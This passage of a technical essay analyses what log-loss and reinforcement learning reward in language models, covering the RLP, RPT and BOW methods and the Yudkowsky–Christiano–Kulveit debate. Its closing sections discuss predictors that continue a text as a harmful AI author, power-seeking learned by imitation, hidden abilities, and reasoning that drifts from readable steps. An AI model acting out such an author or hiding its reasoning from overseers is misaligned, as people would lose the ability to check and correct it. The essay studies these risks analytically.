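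Log-loss acts like a reward of 1/q for sampling the right token, where q is the probability the model gives that token. A model that gives the right lemma a probability of 1/8 would sample it one time in eight, and a reward of 8 exactly offsets how rarely it is sampled.

A verifier gives a reward of 1 for success, however rare success is. If we treat the choice as a single step, the average push on the right candidate's raw score is then q(1 − q), compared with 1 − q for log-loss. At q = 1/8, that is 0.11 against 0.875. At q = 1/4,096, it is 0.0002 against almost 1. A common method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If none of 16 answers is right, the model learns nothing from that problem. That happens 12% of the time when the chance of success is 1/8, and 99.6% of the time when it is 1/4,096. Log-loss avoids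 this difficulty because the text supplies the right answer. The two methods therefore suit different stages of training, since log-loss can make the right step likely enough to appear in samples, and a verifier's rewards can then make it more likely.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether this second stage teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly concentrated probability on solutions the base model could already produce, and had lost some others.

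The averages Wu and colleagues report from their own reinforcement learning look similar. The table shows how three models did across six sets of mathematics problems after 100 and 1,000 training steps.

| Model | Single attempts right, step 100 | Single attempts right, step 1,000 | Right at least once in 64, step 100 | Right at least once in 64, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 13.90% | 20.49% | 48.21% | 50.99% |
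| 10B | 8.44% | 14.37% | 45.05% | 47.52% |
| 20B | 25.63% | 34.79% | 64.95% | 65.55% |

The largest model gained nine points on single attempts and less than one point over 64 attempts. Concentrating a hedge would produce this pattern. But the runs were short, the models were small, and the table starts after the first 100 training steps.

Critics of Yue and colleagues dispute both the measure and the length of training. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model with many attempts often reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, as judged by another language model, the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the base model. This objection is reasonable for AIME, because its answers are between 0 and 999 and a lucky guess can be correct. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer and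 reported success on some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as ability. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance of getting each hard step right from 1/8 to 90%. For a single step, the base model could match this with a few dozen attempts and a checker. For a proof with twenty independent steps, the trained model succeeds 12% of the time, while the base model would need about 10^18 attempts. Every step was already among the base model's options, but no one could have obtained the proof by sampling from it. So training that only concentrates probability on short steps can still make new long solutions possible in practice.

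### Rewarding thought before the next token

Several groups have tried to combine the two stages by rewarding a model for thinking before it predicts ordinary text. In reinforcement pre-training (RPT), which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes out its reasoning and then commits to a continuation. It gets a reward of 1 if the continuation matches the text and 0 otherwise. RPT often uses a second model to filter out easy tokens. At the lemma, RPT lets the model work through a derivation before scoring its prediction for accuracy.

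Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the improvement in log-loss instead. At a chosen position, the model writes a thought c and then predicts the next token x from the context and the thought together. The reward is

r(c) = ln p(x | context, c) − ln p̄(x | context)

The second term is the prediction of a comparison model that doesn't think. If that model hedges evenly over the eight lemmas, a thought that rules out four wrong ones gets a reward of 0.69 nats, and a thought that finds the right one with certainty gets 2.08. A misleading thought that lowers the right lemma's probability to 2% gets −1.83. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in log-loss relative to the comparison model. At a hard step, the method therefore rewards the residual gain, which the model can achieve without fitting the derivation into one forward pass.

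The comparison model is a slowly moving average of the network's own past weights. If it stayed fixed, the improving network would move too far away from it, and if it followed without delay, the reward would shrink towards zero. For each position, the network writes at least two thoughts, and training makes the tokens of the better ones more likely. The reward needs no checker, so any text will do. But writing thoughts for every token would take too much compute, so the researchers used one randomly chosen token per document. Most such tokens are easy to predict, so a thought there can bring little reward.

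The table shows average benchmark scores for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Ordinary training means further next-token training on the same data.

| Benchmarks | Base model | After ordinary training | After RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 24.35 | 30.77 | 31.74 |
| Science | 34.50 | 32.01 | 39.68 |
| Overall | 30.32 | 30.85 | 36.03 |

RLP's overall lead of five points comes mostly from science, where ordinary training made the model worse. In mathematics, where we would expect derivations to matter most, it leads by only one point. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP kept its overall lead when they equalised computation by giving ordinary training 35 times as much data, and that it also beat RPT by nearly 4%. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the overall scores were 42.51 with RLP and 39.90 with ordinary training.

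RLP raised the overall score of a 12-billion-parameter model from 42.81 to 61.32. In science, the model trained with RLP at first led the model without it by 23 points, but by less than 6 after both went through the same later training. Some of the early gain may therefore come from things that later training also teaches, such as reasoning before answering.

### Thinking about several answers

In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that both methods push a model to argue for a single answer when several are plausible. In their example, a passage describes Mary, who works in a hospital with patients and other medical staff, and stops at "Mary is a". The next word is "nurse", which the model already prefers to "doctor". Rewarding the model based on that word can reinforce reasoning in which "nurse" is the only possibility.

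How far this objection holds depends on the reward. Suppose such texts continue with "nurse" 70% of the time and "doctor" 30%. With RPT's exact-match reward, always answering "nurse" earns 0.70 on average, while answering "nurse" 70% of the time and "doctor" 30% earns 0.58, so training favours thoughts that lead the model to always answer "nurse". RLP's reward is based on log-loss, so it favours thoughts that lead the model to give "nurse" a 70% probability and "doctor" 30%.

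BOW has the model describe the plausible next words without arguing for one of them. A second language model with fixed weights reads this description, but not the original text, and predicts the next token. The reward is the probability it gives to the true token, so a description that narrows the options without naming the right word can earn partial credit. But a reward equal to a probability still encourages overconfidence, as the exact-match reward does. Shen and colleagues soften the second model's probabilities, which limits this effect, but they still saw descriptions shrink to a few candidate words or favour one answer in longer prose. They therefore added a penalty when the second model's prediction from the description differs too much from its prediction from the original text.

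They trained two instruction-tuned models on about 45,000 positions in narrative prose, chosen because predicting the next word required some inference. The table shows each model's mean score over ten reasoning benchmarks, calculated from the individual results. The exact-match and log-likelihood rows show results for simplified versions of RPT and RLP.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
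| None | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Exact-match reward | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| Log-likelihood gain | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| BOW without the penalty | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| BOW with the penalty | 70.8 | 67.4 |

The exact-match reward did clearly worst, as expected from the arithmetic. The log-likelihood reward left the average almost unchanged, and BOW improved it by about a point at best. On two tests of ambiguous language, the version with the penalty best kept several meanings open. These results are useful evidence about hedging, but they provide little evidence about long derivations because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge.

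### Reshaping log-loss itself

Wu and colleagues kept ordinary next-token prediction and changed only the reward hidden inside log-loss. They replaced 1/q with

(1/q)^((1 − q)^β)

where β = 0 gives ordinary log-loss. When the true token has a probability of 1/8, its reward is 8. With β = −0.25 the reward rises to 8.6, and with β = 0.5 it falls to 7.0. The first setting produces more concentrated predictions and the second flatter ones. In two other versions, they left this reward alone and changed how training treats wrong tokens. One penalised all wrong tokens outside the model's top 100, and the other gave a small reward to wrong tokens inside the top 100.

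They pretrained models with each objective on 500 billion tokens, continued training them on 100 billion tokens with more reasoning content, and then applied 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows the average percentage of single attempts that were correct at the end of training.

| Pretraining objective | 4B | 10B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-loss | 20.49 | 14.37 | 34.79 |
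| Higher reward for the true token | 21.34 | 16.18 | 36.06 |
| Lower reward for the true token | 21.37 | 14.49 | 32.41 |
| Penalty outside the top 100 | 21.25 | 16.50 | 36.02 |
| Reward for wrong tokens in the top 100 | 21.19 | 14.74 | 34.13 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that more concentrated predictions help reinforcement learning more than flatter ones, even though flatter ones give the model more to explore. This held for the two larger models, which gained one to two points, but the 4B model did about equally well with all four changes. The flatter setting also backfired early in reinforcement learning, when the models' predictions quickly became much narrower and their answers much shorter.

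The lemma example helps explain the results for the penalty outside the top 100. Spreading probability over the eight plausible lemmas gives a search a chance of finding the right one, whereas probability on the other 9,992 only wastes attempts. If 20% of the probability goes to hopeless tokens at each of twenty steps, only about 1% of attempts avoid them all. Training can remove that probability without finding a derivation, and every later search for one then takes fewer attempts.

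## What kind of thinking the incentive selects

Two models can reach the same log-loss by different kinds of thinking. One might work out what is true and then adjust for what the author would write. Another might reproduce the author's reasoning a line at a time, never reaching a conclusion before the author does. Much of the dispute that began in 2023 is about which of these a trained network resembles, and the answer affects how well a model's writing shows what it can do.

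### A reward that continues past the human level

Yudkowsky concluded from the difficulty of prediction that training keeps pushing a network beyond human ability, and that a network that gets there probably won't think the way people do. He was arguing against the view that even enormous networks must stop at human intelligence because humans wrote the internet. One participant in the discussion described skilled Google engineers who held this view until they heard the hash example.

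Kulveit objected to the comparison between the two tasks. He argued that human brains also predict their next sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. His example was a friend who had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, which takes a brain that can model the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to compare the tasks at perfect performance, and agreed that his claim would be false in that form. He later confirmed another participant's reading of his claim, which was that predicting text is harder than doing what people do only as well as people do it. That participant pointed out that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and computing digits of π.

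One defender restated the claim to say that the loss gradient still points towards greater ability when a network has roughly human skills. This is stronger than saying that a lower loss exists somewhere, and it doesn't hold at steps that resemble parity, where the gradient gives almost no direction to a network that hedges evenly.

The size of the reward also depends on whether the author found the right answer. One commenter asked how a future GPT trained only on human chess games would do against the chess engine Stockfish. He expected it to lose badly, because its effort would go into modelling how a player like Magnus Carlsen thinks. Suppose a position has five plausible moves, and players choose the objectively best one 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. A predictor that can't tell which move is best has a loss of 1.61 nats. One that finds the best move and knows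 how often players choose it has a loss of 1.50. Finding the best move therefore lowers the loss by only 0.10 nats here, and it doesn't lower the loss at all in positions where players choose the best move no more often than the others.

This limit doesn't apply when the author only had to observe the answer. If a paper reports whether a drug worked, a predictor that understands the drug can get the full reduction in loss. So log-loss rewards going beyond the author mainly at reported outcomes and in texts that give a result before what produced it. When the author had to work out a lemma, log-loss rewards reaching the author's answer, though the predictor must do in one forward pass what the author may have spent an afternoon on.

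Yudkowsky's second conclusion, that the network won't think like a person, rests partly on an analogy. Someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't mostly work like flint, and he saw no reason why a predictor of people should mostly work like a person. A reviewer of the post objected that the task's difficulty adds nothing to this argument, since a different task would lead to different thinking whether or not it was harder.

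Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 blog post, argues more generally that a training objective doesn't describe the thoughts it produces. Evolution selected people for surviving and reproducing, but a person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one. The post's main example from AI is how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Anthropic researchers found that the model represents the current line's character count as a position on a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares such counts by rotating the curves.

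Nobody would describe their own typing that way, though the post adds that the human brain may track location with something just as odd. The line-break example and the two parallel paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 support Yudkowsky at the level of mechanisms. They don't show whether a model's longer chains of reasoning follow human steps.

### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

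In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano said that the loss function alone can't determine whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it.

In the proof about exchanging a limit and an integral, a model that silently checks the functions and then names dominated convergence is thinking in order to predict. Another model might only predict that a mathematician would next write "the functions rise and then fall". Given that sentence, it predicts "so monotone convergence does not apply", and then "dominated convergence". Each prediction is easy given the one before, and the conclusion is correct for the same reason as the mathematician's. On this account, ability comes from copying useful human steps one at a time.

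Christiano proposed a test in which a model predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts a person thinking step by step about what will happen, and the two forecasts are compared. To the extent that the imitated thinker does better, some of the model's ability comes from predicting people. He thought each method was better in some ways, because models have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he expected imitating human steps to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important tasks. He wrote that in the limit the human steps would give a model nothing beyond a little extra computation, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then.

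One could run the test on events that happened after the model's training data ends and compare the log-loss of the two sets of forecasts. If the forecasts with written steps had lower log-loss, either the extra computation or the human ideas that writing gives the network could explain it. A useful control would replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length, so that the network has as many extra positions to compute at but no intermediate conclusions to build on.

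The reasoning models that He and colleagues tested did far worse at competition mathematics without their written working. By Christiano's criterion, most of their mathematical ability is therefore in the written steps. But reinforcement learning had shaped many such models, so their steps may no longer be those a person would write.

Forecasting systems now work much more like the imitated thinker than like the direct predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes programs that take an ordinary model through a long research process. The author asked one, made by the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and after five it put the chance at 7%. It reasoned that halving the rate would require several things together, including a treatment that worked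 against more than 200 viruses and a public willing to use it for a mild illness. A careful human forecaster would break the question down the same way. However, the websites also gave the program new information, so this is not a fair comparison with a direct prediction. The post also reports large trading profits, but those reports come from the founders of such companies.

How much a superhuman predictor could gain on news stories depends on how predictable events are. If the best possible forecaster of a set of yes-or-no events is right 65% of the time and always gives its answer a 65% probability, its loss is 0.65 nats, only 0.05 less than if it always said 50%. With 90% in place of 65%, the gain is 0.37. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues.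 Daniel Reeves, one of the study's researchers, thinks this suggests that people may already be near the limit. The post replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, and gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people. Something like that must be true for news to provide much of the pressure towards superhuman ability in Yudkowsky's argument.

Technical writing offers a version of the test with less chance in it. Ranard (2026), a physicist at Caltech, designed a benchmark in which a model sees part of a paper and the beginning of a displayed equation, and writes a forecast of the rest. A separate model then scores the true ending with and without the forecast, so the forecast is worth

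ln p(ending | context, forecast) − ln p(ending | context)

The control replaces the forecast with recent context. The paper supplies the answers, so no one has to label them. If a model's forecasts score much higher when it reasons in writing first, the improvement comes from the written steps. If its immediate forecasts score nearly as high, it must have found the ending internally or recognised it from similar papers. The score reflects habits of notation as well as mathematics, so one would also have to compare equations that require a derivation with ones that don't.

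Log-loss does reward some thinking ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a chess game, where considering later moves helps to predict the next one. It also says that training adjusts the computation at each position to be useful at later positions, because later tokens can draw on it through attention. For example, Haiku prepared "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the line. A model therefore does some thinking in order to predict, even if most of its long reasoning comes from reproducing steps.

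### What a bounded predictor leaves out

In Kulveit's account, neither people nor GPTs have unlimited resources for prediction, so each has to allocate limited computation to reduce its prediction error as far as possible. He called this cognitive economy. He argued that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what would minimize its loss. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but the difficulty of that task reveals hardly anything about them.

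Kulveit objected to the example that Yudkowsky had called perhaps the simplest. Someone makes up random words, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a sufficiently powerful mind gives "mongo" a probability of 20% before hearing it. Yudkowsky said that GPTs were not at this level. Kulveit thought that such a mind would be so far beyond superintelligence that the example misleads people's intuition, and that any mind we can imagine would spend little effort on text that is recognizably random.

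Comparing gains and capacity supports him. If a predictor spells out the invented word "mongo" with an average loss of 2 nats per letter, its total loss on the word is 10 nats. Giving the whole word a probability of 20% would reduce that to 1.61 nats. If such words turn up once in ten million tokens, predicting them this well lowers the average loss by less than a millionth of a nat per token. Learning the habit of using contractions lowers the average loss about 600 times as much and doesn't require a model of anyone's mind.

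But the same trade-off favours part of what Yudkowsky described. He thought that most of the work in predicting "mongo" would be figuring out exactly who is talking. Knowing the writer's education, native language and opinions helps at almost every token that follows. If it saves only 0.01 nats per token on average, it reduces the total loss by 20 times as much as the contractions do. Log loss therefore rewards a bounded predictor for becoming superhuman at recognising authors, with almost no reward for becoming superhuman at inverting their random choices.

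Kulveit divided human errors in a similar way, into random and systematic ones. The predictor can only hedge on random errors, as it would on lottery numbers. For systematic errors, the method that takes the least computation is often to run the process that produced them. Suppose a pupil who adds 36 and 59 forgets to carry the one 30% of the time and writes 85. The best prediction puts 0.7 on 95 and 0.3 on 85, with an average loss of 0.61 nats. A predictor that puts 99% on the right answer and 1% on the pupil's usual mistake has an average loss of 1.39. Getting the lower loss with the least computation means adding correctly, adding again without the carry as the pupil does, and estimating how often the pupil forgets it.

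Cognitive economy doesn't permanently limit what models learn, since a skill that takes too much capacity for one model may be worth learning for a larger one. It also describes what an ideal allocation of capacity would favour, but gradient descent can fail to find a skill worth learning, as it does on the path-star graphs. Kulveit and Yudkowsky can both be right, since one describes the direction of the incentive and the other describes how weak it is at the hardest steps.

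### Wide at each step, deep only in writing

The evidence on trained models suggests a possibility that none of the three set out in this form. At any single step, a model may be far better than a person at listing and weighing plausible continuations, but limited in how long a derivation it can carry out internally. It would then make up for this limit by writing down intermediate results.

Log-loss and the network's design both favor learning many separate things over carrying out long derivations. A model can learn one more lemma, author or idiom separately, and each lowers the loss a little, whereas a long derivation often helps only if all of it works and fits into one forward pass. Even small language models beat people at guessing the next token, but the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained managed only a few updates of the cellular automaton rule 30 in one pass.

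In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, LessWrong users dxu and habryka discussed whether a model trained on human text would become intelligent internally before its writing matched a person's. habryka strongly expected it to develop many vastly superhuman capabilities. His examples were remembering facts, predicting text and writing code quickly, which all involve breadth or speed. The dialogue also contains a reason to expect weakness over long stretches. People learn from consequences that arrive many words later to avoid lines of thought that lead them astray, while a model that copies their text can keep making the same wrong turn. Pipis and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained on walks that never entered a wrong arm.

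Breadth combined with written checks can still produce superhuman results. Suppose a mathematician knows five of the eight plausible lemmas and tests each of them perfectly. If the right lemma is equally likely to be any of the eight, she finds it 62.5% of the time. A model lists all eight and tests them in writing, with an independent 95% chance of getting each test right. It gets all eight right 66% of the time, so it does slightly better than she does, though it is worse at each individual test. Its steps could all look ordinary to her, except that it considered three lemmas she didn't know.

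On this view, many familiar tests can't distinguish a model that solves problems from one that only writes well. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* asks how many faces each half of a cube has after a cut. An older Llama model answered three, which is half the number in the question, whereas current models get it right. The article interprets this as progress from guessing to something like visualising the cut. Finding out where the progress happened would require testing the newer models on shapes that their training text doesn't describe and having them answer without writing out any working.

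Several results would count against this view. The most direct would be a base model that gives sharp, accurate predictions on new problems in one pass, even as the number of necessary serial steps grows well beyond what its layers seem to allow. Another would be models answering just as well after someone scrambled or replaced their written reasoning, because the depth would then not come from the text. The claim about breadth would fail if specialists reading unpublished proofs regularly listed good lemmas to which a model gave almost no probability.

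So far, the evidence for limited depth comes mostly from small networks, arithmetic and artificial puzzles. A design that runs its layers a variable number of times before each token could also change the answer, even if it were still trained on log-loss.

### What imitation passes on

Some proposals for making AI safe rely on a model staying close to what people would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examines this idea. A developer could give a pure predictor the opening of a document that a careful researcher would write, and use its continuation. The paper warns that the model might instead predict that the likely author was an AI with harmful aims, and continue the document as that AI would.

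The danger grows with the quality of the text the developer asks for. Suppose the model initially gives a 95% probability to a human author and 5% to an AI. If the text opens with the promise of a result that 1 in 1,000 human authors and 1 in 10 AI authors could deliver, Bayes' rule raises the AI's share to 84%. Asking for work that people can ordinarily produce leaves the AI's share near 5%. Recognising the likely author depends on breadth, so limited depth at each step would not remove this problem, although it would limit what the imagined AI could work out without writing it down.

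If hedging dominates, most of a model's mistakes should be ones a person might have made. A wrong lemma would be one of the seven a mathematician could reasonably have tried, and a colleague checking the proof would know what to look for. Written reasoning would also be good evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model couldn't have found the answer without it.

This doesn't make its values safe. A model that hedges over who wrote a text also hedges over the writer's character. If 2% of the people who might have written a text would act cruelly at a given point, a calibrated model writes the cruel continuation 2% of the time. Over 100 independent decisions like this, the chance of at least one cruel continuation is 87%. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* also notes that a model can acquire power-seeking behaviour by learning to predict agents that seek power, even if its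 training doesn't otherwise encourage it.

If solving dominates, the predictor does problem-solving that its text doesn't show. The model that predicts the pupil's addition has computed 95 even when it writes 85. Yudkowsky compared such a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their errors and act them out. Her performance is little evidence of how error-prone she is. A model's kind and modest writing would then be evidence about the character it is predicting, but a poor guide to the abilities that a different prompt or later training could bring out.

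A network can have hidden abilities without having hidden aims. Log-loss rewards the network for computing 95 only because this helps it predict the pupil, and its loss would rise if it manipulated readers in ways no writer would. If the network's ability is wide but shallow, its most likely hidden ability is knowledge, such as who wrote a passage or which of the writer's claims are false. It would still have to work through a long plan in the text, where people could read it as long as the words kept their ordinary meaning.

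### Whether later training has made the question obsolete

Developers now train their models on much more than human text. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the question of what a model trained only to predict people could do "academic in 2024", because developers were already using synthetic data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, though he still thought this simpler question was good practice. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, contrasts pretraining, in which a model learns only from existing text, with reinforcement learning, in which it also learns from text it writes itself.

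The objection is right about the ceiling. In the chess example, finding the best move saved a predictor only 0.10 nats because players often miss it. A program that rewards winning gives that move full credit even if no person would ever play it. Whether log-loss alone would train a network to exceed human ability therefore matters less than it did in 2023. The successes of current models are also weak evidence for either side, since they don't show what prediction training alone would have achieved.

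Christiano's account is also less reassuring under reinforcement learning. A model may start with steps it copied from people, but grading only the final answer doesn't reward human steps over others that reach the same answer. With enough of this training, the model could move to abbreviations or arguments that work but that nobody would have written. Its errors would then no longer have to be steps a person might plausibly have written.

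The limits on a single forward pass still apply despite the objection, because no reward adds layers to the network. The hedge that pretraining leaves behind also still matters, because a model can't learn from a correct answer that it never samples. Later training can only choose between the lemmas that pretraining taught the model to consider, at least until that training runs long enough to build new combinations.

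Developers often train on synthetic data with ordinary log-loss, so the arithmetic of hedging is the same whether a person or a model wrote the text. But synthetic text can leave out less of the thinking. A mathematician may publish a lemma after a week of failed attempts, and the predictor has to make up for that missing work in one pass. A synthetic solution that includes its working spreads the same reasoning over many short steps, so the network can lower its loss without long internal derivations. Training on such text should push a model further towards reasoning in writing.

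Researchers can measure how human that writing remains by having the original base model score the reasoning its successor writes after reinforcement learning. If the base model's log-loss on that reasoning stays close to its log-loss on human solutions to the same problems, the successor is still using steps that people might take. A steady rise during training would mean that the successor is moving away from such steps, and that the kind of thinking that prediction selected is a worse guide to how it now thinks.
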